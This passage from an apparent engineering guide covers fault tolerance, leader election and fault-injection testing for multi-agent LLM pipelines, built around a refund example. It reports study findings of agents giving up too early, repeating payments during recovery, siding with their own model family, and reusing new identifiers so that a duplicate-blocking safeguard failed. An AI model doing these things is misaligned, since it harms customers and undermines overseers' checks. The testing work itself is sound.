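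With six faulty agents in a fully connected network, 81% of the final answers were right on maths questions and 74% on a test of safety judgement. The shape of the network made a big difference on the safety test. In a star, where every agent talks only to the one in the centre, 94% of the final answers were right when the faulty agents were on the outside, but only 34% were right when the centre was faulty. This suggests that a pipeline with its coordinator in the centre is vulnerable when the coordinator fails.

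But the "faulty" agents ran an older model, GPT-3.5, and answered normally rather than deliberately misleading the others, while the sound agent ran GPT-4o-mini. In the fully connected network, 63% of the seven agents' first answers to the maths questions were right. That is an average of more than four out of seven, so at least half of the supposedly faulty agents must have been right on a typical question. The study also used only ten questions per subject, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one badly.

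Adding extra weight for confident agents had mixed results when the agents reported their own confidence. The share of right answers rose from 70% to 90% on maths in the fully connected network, but fell from 17% to 4% on the safety test with a faulty central agent.

A different version estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers. In a test with two Llama models, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the group's answer was right every time, in every network. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

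None of this disproves the bound, which has to hold against any behaviour, even that of an agent that is wrong but completely confident. The forecasting agent that misread "10.5K" would probably have been that confident.

### Language models that hold their own elections

Several groups have tested whether agents can choose a leader or agree on something just by talking.

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller et al., 2025) placed agents in networks where each could write only to its neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent had to state whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes. Results for groups of 4 to 16 agents ranged from 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which are now old models.

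In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. The agents had no preference about which number was chosen, and in the main test none was faulty, yet they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Most of the failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong value. The models were small, and the larger one, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Merely warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

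The most encouraging results come from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which mixed newer open models from up to five families. In each round, every agent voted for a leader and messaged two other agents of its choice. The group had 20 rounds to elect a leader, who needed at least 75% of the votes.

| Test | Group size | Success |
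|---|---|---|
| Grötschla and colleagues, choosing a leader, ten models | 4 to 16 | 19% to 100%, depending on the model |
| The same with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 to 16 | 69% |
| The same with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Near zero |
| Berdoz and colleagues, agreeing on a number | 4 | 46.6% |
| The same | 16 | 33.3% |
| Del Giudice and colleagues, choosing a leader | 9 | 100%, or 96% with model names shown |
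| The same | 12 | 99%, or 86% with model names shown |
| The same | 25 | 99%, or 84% with model names shown |

The drop in the last three rows happened when each agent could see the others' model family. Agents then tended to side with their own family, although the task didn't reward this. They followed the label even when the researchers shuffled the names or replaced them with colours. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding such labels from the agents and keeping them in the coordinating software. They didn't test job titles like "payer" and "checker", which a pipeline can't easily hide.

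The scores aren't directly comparable because the rules differ. In Del Giudice and colleagues' test, a program counted the votes, so a failed election left the group without a leader. In *AgentsNet*, each agent decided for itself whether it had won, so a failure could also leave two self-declared leaders, which is much worse than having none if the pipeline moves money.

*AgentsNet* also shows how one agent's confident mistake can spread. Four agents were choosing coordinators in a network where everyone was connected to everyone. Three of them had worked this out and agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth announced that it was the centre of a star network. Two of the three believed it and dropped the plan, and the group failed.

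A leader that emerges from conversation may not be much use anyway. *Silo-Bench* (2026) counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, groups with such a leader never succeeded, while 33.3% of those without one did. No model's overall success rate on those tasks exceeded 15%, so the 33.3% probably comes from a small number of runs. The leaders may also have emerged because the groups were already struggling, with confused agents all writing to the same one.

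### Elections belong in ordinary code

Suppose the retailer used a current model and got 99% of its elections right. An ordinary program would still be the better choice.

Choosing a leader by conversation is slow and uses a lot of tokens. In Del Giudice and colleagues' test, nine agents needed an average of 6.9 rounds and about 91,000 tokens to pick one. Twenty-five needed 7.9 rounds and 216,000 tokens, or 403,000 with the model names visible. A Raft election usually takes one round of very short messages and no tokens. The agents would also be holding this conversation just after a failure, possibly in the model service that every voter depends on.

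More importantly, the 99% is an average from a test, while Raft is proven to elect at most one leader per term. That holds however slow or confused the agents are, provided that the servers run the algorithm correctly and fail only by stopping.

Anand and Pappas show that a few lines of ordinary code can make a large difference even when models take part in the decision. They had 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, try to agree on a number while faulty agents tried to prevent it. With two faulty agents, well within the classical bound, the group agreed in one of ten trials. With an added filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the group agreed in all ten.

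The faulty agents were easy for the filter to handle because they pushed toward the extremes it removes. The filter also works only on numbers, so it can't be applied to plans, which have no highest or lowest value to discard.

A company can decide calmly in advance which agent understands the job well enough to replace the coordinator, name it as the standby, and make sure it has the right access. The best argument for letting the models choose the replacement is that they can make that judgement too. Raft's rule about up-to-date logs is a crude version of it that doesn't test whether a candidate would plan well. But if the workers elect the notifier, it gains the power to assign payments, which is outside its role.

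AWS suggests an arbiter that steps in only when agents disagree, which is a reasonable place to use judgement. A model could do this for the retailer, for example by deciding whether the checker or the bookkeeper is right about an amount, but it shouldn't decide which agent is in charge.

The retailer therefore needs one coordinator, a database that keeps its records, and a program that restarts the coordinator, but not an election among its agents. If the business grows and an hour's outage becomes expensive, it can add a named standby on another machine, with a lease from a service that runs Raft or a similar protocol. If neither coordinator can get the lease, the payer should finish the orders it already has, and the restarting program should call a person.

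## Testing recovery by causing failures on purpose

Most of the recovery code in the refund pipeline runs only when something fails, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed until the payer stops responding. Engineers find such mistakes by injecting faults into a test copy of the system. The retailer's copy needs a stand-in payment service that behaves like the real one but moves no money.

### Choosing the fault and the moment

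Five faults cover most of what can go wrong with the agents themselves:

- kill a worker
- delay a worker until the coordinator might suspect it
- cut a worker's output short
- wake a worker after its replacement has started
- kill the coordinator

Testing the fourth requires freezing the process instead of killing it, because a killed process can't resume. Tests should include both brief and lasting faults in outside services, since retrying didn't fix the faults that Chen and colleagues left in place.

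For payments, the timing of a fault matters as much as its type. The tester should kill the payer before it sends refund 24, while the service is processing the refund, and in the dangerous gap between the service paying and its reply arriving.

Killing the payer at random would rarely hit the gap between payment and reply. If that gap lasts half a second and the payer spends 30 seconds on each refund, only one random kill in 60 lands in it. It is better to have the stand-in service make the payment, hold back its reply and trigger the kill. *Atomix* (2026), a paper on a system for undoing and retrying agents' actions, includes a test of this kind, in which the caller gets an error although the tool may already have acted. Jarmak also recommends killing a process while it is saving its state, and doing so while other work is running, because retries may compete with that work.

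A planned fault does not always occur. In *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), Zhou and colleagues scheduled a kill at one particular tool call in each of 200 runs. With one of their two models, the kill happened in 197. They marked the misses "not applied" and left them out of their analysis of the faults' effects. If the payer finishes before the kill arrives, the run does not test recovery.

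### Running the same job without the fault

Agents make mistakes even when nothing has failed, so every test needs a matching run with the same orders and no fault. Zhou and colleagues sent their fault-free runs through the same interception software, set to change nothing, so that the software's presence couldn't account for any difference between the runs.

Matched runs can also show that a safeguard does harm. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) had agents create an issue and write a report in a private installation of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either recovery advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. GPT-4o mini, an old model, met all the requirements in 57.4% of runs with the advice and 65.7% with the reminder.

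In 20 pairs of runs, all involving a rate limit of one or five seconds, only the agent with the reminder succeeded. The agents with the advice made no further tool calls and reported that they couldn't finish. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked, but Gupta couldn't establish that this instruction was the cause. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also did worse with the advice in 17 pairs and better in none. A later version of the advice, which came with information about which steps had actually run, helped agents reach the right final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for the reminder.

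The replacement payer's instructions for the refunds allow it to stop and report unpaid orders, so the retailer should check that it doesn't do so after a five-second rate limit.

Some runs will end without a clear result, and dropping them can distort the comparison. In Gupta's sample, the advice appeared to raise GPT-4.1's success rate by 1.06 percentage points. The true difference could have been from a loss of 4.63 points to a gain of 11.11, depending on how the missing runs would have turned out.

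### Recording what happened outside the pipeline

The tester should count payments at the payment service, because the pipeline's own log may be wrong in the cases being tested. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a study of software that pauses and resumes agents, counted actions at the tool. In one test, an agent paused for approval, and the tool acted once after the approval, as intended. When the researchers resumed the run again with an edited decision, the agent repeated its first answer and the tool acted a second time with the old value.

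Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, compared copies of the database from before a failure, just after it and at the end of the run. The first version of their recording tool skipped large tables, so it showed no changes to any shopping cart. They found the fault by testing the tool on cases where they already knew what should appear. The retailer should also test its recording tool before testing any recovery, by making one deliberate double payment and confirming that the tool records it.

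### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it for the refunds |
|---|---|
| Detection time | From the fault until the coordinator declares the payer failed, with undetected faults listed separately |
| False alarms | Times the coordinator replaces a worker that is still working properly |
| Tasks completed | Runs in which every customer receives the right amount once |
| Repeated effects | Customers the payment service pays more than once |
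| Lost effects | Approved refunds that never go out, including any that the pipeline reports as paid |
| Work nobody took over | Tasks still assigned to a dead worker when the run ends |
| Out-of-scope actions | Requests outside the written task, including those the gateway refuses |
| Recovery time | From the fault until the replacement makes its first correct payment |
| Added cost | Extra tokens, running time and staff time compared with the clean run |

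Average detection time covers only the faults that the coordinator noticed, so undetected faults need a separate line in the results. Improving one measure can also worsen another. As with leases, a shorter timer cuts detection time but causes more false alarms. Similarly, a pipeline that refuses every payment avoids duplicates but completes no payments.

Trofimov and Novikov give an example of that second conflict. They worked out what would have happened if the software had blocked any call identical to an earlier successful one. Of 30 runs with harmful recoveries, the rule would have blocked every harmful action in 14 to 18, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But it would have blocked necessary actions in 30 runs, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

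A pipeline behaves correctly if it withholds refund 24 until a person checks it, even though the run doesn't count as completed. The tester should record held refunds separately so that the safest design doesn't look like one of the worst.

### How a successful run can hide damage

Many benchmarks record only whether the agent finished its task. An agent that pays all 60 customers but pays one of them twice can still pass. Trofimov and Novikov cite an earlier study, Rubicon, which found that the τ²-bench benchmark's scoring program accepted a duplicated refund.

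Their own study used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated shopping, mail and payment applications. The agents wrote short programs that made several changes, and some programs failed, without any injected fault, after the first changes had taken effect. The researchers estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%) did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an action. The others deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

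The figure applies mostly to shopping tasks, and one setup of a small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. Even so, counting duplicates isn't enough, because an automatic rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

A safeguard can also fail while switched on. In a pilot with 17 of these cases, the researchers added software that refused to repeat any action with a known identifier, but let the model choose the identifiers. Harm occurred in five cases with the software and six without it. The model had often given the same action a new identifier. A test that checked only whether every call had an identifier would have missed this problem.

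Conversely, an agent can reach the correct result through a bad procedure. In Gupta's main experiment, 318 of 1,879 runs left GitLab in the right state but failed the full requirements, nearly always because the agent had skipped required reading. A replacement payer could likewise get every refund right without checking the payment history.

### Five tools for injecting faults

AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, injects faults by intercepting the replies that agents receive from the model service. In tests on programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, these faults lowered the success rate of MapCoder, a chain of agents, by 48.6 percentage points on average. Three less linear systems lost 18 to 24 points. Cutting replies short did the most damage. Diagnosis methods identified that fault only 4.3% of the time, because a shortened reply can pass for a complete one.

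In the project's own figures, MapCoder did worst with all four models, but the order of the other three systems varied with the model. This contradicts the claim on the project's page that the systems rank in the same order whichever model runs them.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that designs in which agents review and correct work in a loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear designs collapse. But each design ran on a different kind of task, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. The stronger model did worse in one test, where they told a reviewing agent to trust another agent's answers without checking, then put errors in those answers. With GPT-5, the system still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had solved before, compared with 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored the bad instruction.

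Zhang and colleagues catalogued the traces of each fault using AgentChaosBench, a set of faulty runs. They also asked five models to name the fault from the logs. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. They tested three models with and without the log of a matching clean run, and all three did better with it, which is another reason to keep clean runs.

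Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present the fourth tool, llmmas-otel, in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. When they delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, the whole job took 48 seconds longer on average. Delaying one message by a second added an average of 59 seconds. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the averages. The researchers attribute the slowdown to effects that spread through later steps, but some of it is probably normal variation between runs.

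*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) reports that rate limits hurt agents more than any other type of fault it tested. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75%). That difference is too small to rely on, and the models are old.

| Tool | What it can inject | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AgentChaos | Errors, timeouts, and empty, shortened or garbled replies from the model service, once or repeatedly | The input, output, timing and token use of every model call |
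| MAS-FIRE, by Jia and colleagues | 15 faults, made by changing instructions, rewriting replies or rerouting messages | Whether the agents reacted, fixed the fault and finished the task |
| AgentChaosBench, by Zhang and colleagues | Ten faults in tools, model calls, safety checks and messages between agents | Full logs of 250 faulty and 25 clean runs |
| llmmas-otel, by Seyedghorban and colleagues | Delayed, dropped or shortened messages, and failing tool or model calls | Each phase, agent step, message and call, with the injected fault marked |
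| ReliabilityBench, by Aayush Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits, and partial or outdated tool results, for single agents | The final state of simulated calendars, bookings, support tickets and orders |

None of the five kills an agent's process, wakes an old agent or kills the coordinator. Using llmmas-otel to drop all of the payer's messages would make the payer look dead to the other agents, which is useful for testing false alarms. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the manual for a program that coordinates coding agents, describes built-in commands for an agent dying mid-task, a rate limit, a missing file and a full disk. In other pipelines, ordinary operating-system commands can kill or freeze a process.

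Only ReliabilityBench routinely checks the final state of the systems the agents act on, which are simulated. The retailer can use these tools to cause faults in model calls and messages, but it will have to build the stand-in payment service itself.

### What a six-second recovery time means

*MTTR-A* (Barak Or, 2025) adapts mean time to recovery, a standard measure for computer systems, to groups of agents. Over 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.46 seconds, replanning 5.94, and returning to an earlier state 6.99. The 21 recoveries that needed human approval took a median of 12.22 seconds.

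These numbers are weak evidence of how real pipelines behave. A fault occurred when a search for news articles returned a match below a set score, or sometimes at random. The program then picked one of the four responses by weighted chance and simulated how long it would take. No person approved anything, so the 12 seconds comes from a delay Or wrote into the program. A real employee might answer in a minute or the next morning. The experiment also didn't test whether the recovered agents produced correct work.

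The measurement also starts when the system detects the fault, at least in the formal definition. If the retailer's coordinator took ten minutes to detect that the payer had failed and six seconds to replace it, the measured time would be six seconds.

Or writes that the system spent about 8% of its time on recovery. The average gap between faults was 6.73 seconds, and Or's own formula for the share of time the system works normally gives

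6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%,

so it spent about 48% of its time recovering. The 8% seems to come from a different score, 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077, where a higher value is better.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the retailer kills the payer 200 times just after a payment and no customer receives the money twice. The true rate of repeats could still be well above zero. If each trial has a chance *p* of producing a repeat, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%. For 200 trials,

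*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

When no failures occur in a set of trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Xu's runtime never repeated an action in 200 crash and duplicate-request trials, so the limit on its rate of repeated actions is about 1.5% under those conditions, if the trials were independent.

| Trials with no repeats | Highest true rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
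|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the retailer needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 2,995, trials with no repeats. If one repeat occurs in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 0.16%. After engineers fix the cause, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

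These rates are per failure, not per refund. If the payer failed at this point once a week, a 1.5% rate would mean one double payment about every 15 months, and a 0.1% rate would mean one about every 19 years. With double payments of €200 or less, the retailer might reasonably settle for 200 trials, but a company sending €200,000 payments should not.

The tester has to vary the orders, amounts, timing and position of the fault, because 3,000 repetitions of one case don't count as 3,000 independent trials. Trials with live agents are also slow. If a full run takes 20 minutes, 3,000 of them take 1,000 hours. A scripted payer that sends prepared requests could finish a short trial in ten seconds, so 3,000 would take a little over eight hours. Scripted trials can test the gateway and the action log, which are ordinary code, but not whether a live replacement agent would obey a hold on refund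 24.

### A test plan for the refund pipeline

The retailer should therefore run two sets of tests. The scripted set kills the payer 3,000 times between the payment and the reply, with varied orders. The live set runs the real agents on 60 different batches of 60 orders, once per batch under each condition below.

| Fault | When | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| None | | One correct payment per customer, and no worker replaced |
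| Kill the payer | Before it sends refund 24, while the service processes it, and after the service pays but before it replies | No customer paid twice, and refund 24 either settled or held for a person |
| Delay the payer | During a model call, for half and then twice the coordinator's time limit | The coordinator waits out the short delay and acts on the long one |
| Cut the checker's output short | After 50 of 60 approvals | The coordinator reports ten missing approvals, and the payer leaves those orders alone |
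| Freeze the payer, then wake it | After its replacement has paid refund 30 | The gateway refuses the old payer, which stops trying |
| Kill the coordinator | After it withdraws the payer's claim but before it starts a new payer | The restarted coordinator starts exactly one payer |
| Refuse the new payer access | At its first payment | It reports the refusal and tries no other route |

Three kill times and two delay lengths bring the total to ten conditions and 600 live runs. At 20 minutes per run, ten copies of the pipeline working in parallel could finish in 20 hours. Sixty runs of a condition without a problem rule out only problems that occur in more than about 5% of runs, so the live tests are for finding common agent mistakes.

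Comparing out-of-scope requests between the killed-payer runs and the clean runs would also measure directly whether reassignment causes scope creep in this pipeline.

The retailer should write down the pass marks before the first run. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends setting them for each scenario, including the acceptable recovery time and loss of service, and repeating the experiments at least monthly. AWS also advises blocking a new release if it handles failures worse than the last one. For the refunds, one double payment or one payment outside the approved list should block the release. The retailer should also repeat the live tests whenever it changes the model or the agents' instructions, even if the gateway's code stays the same.
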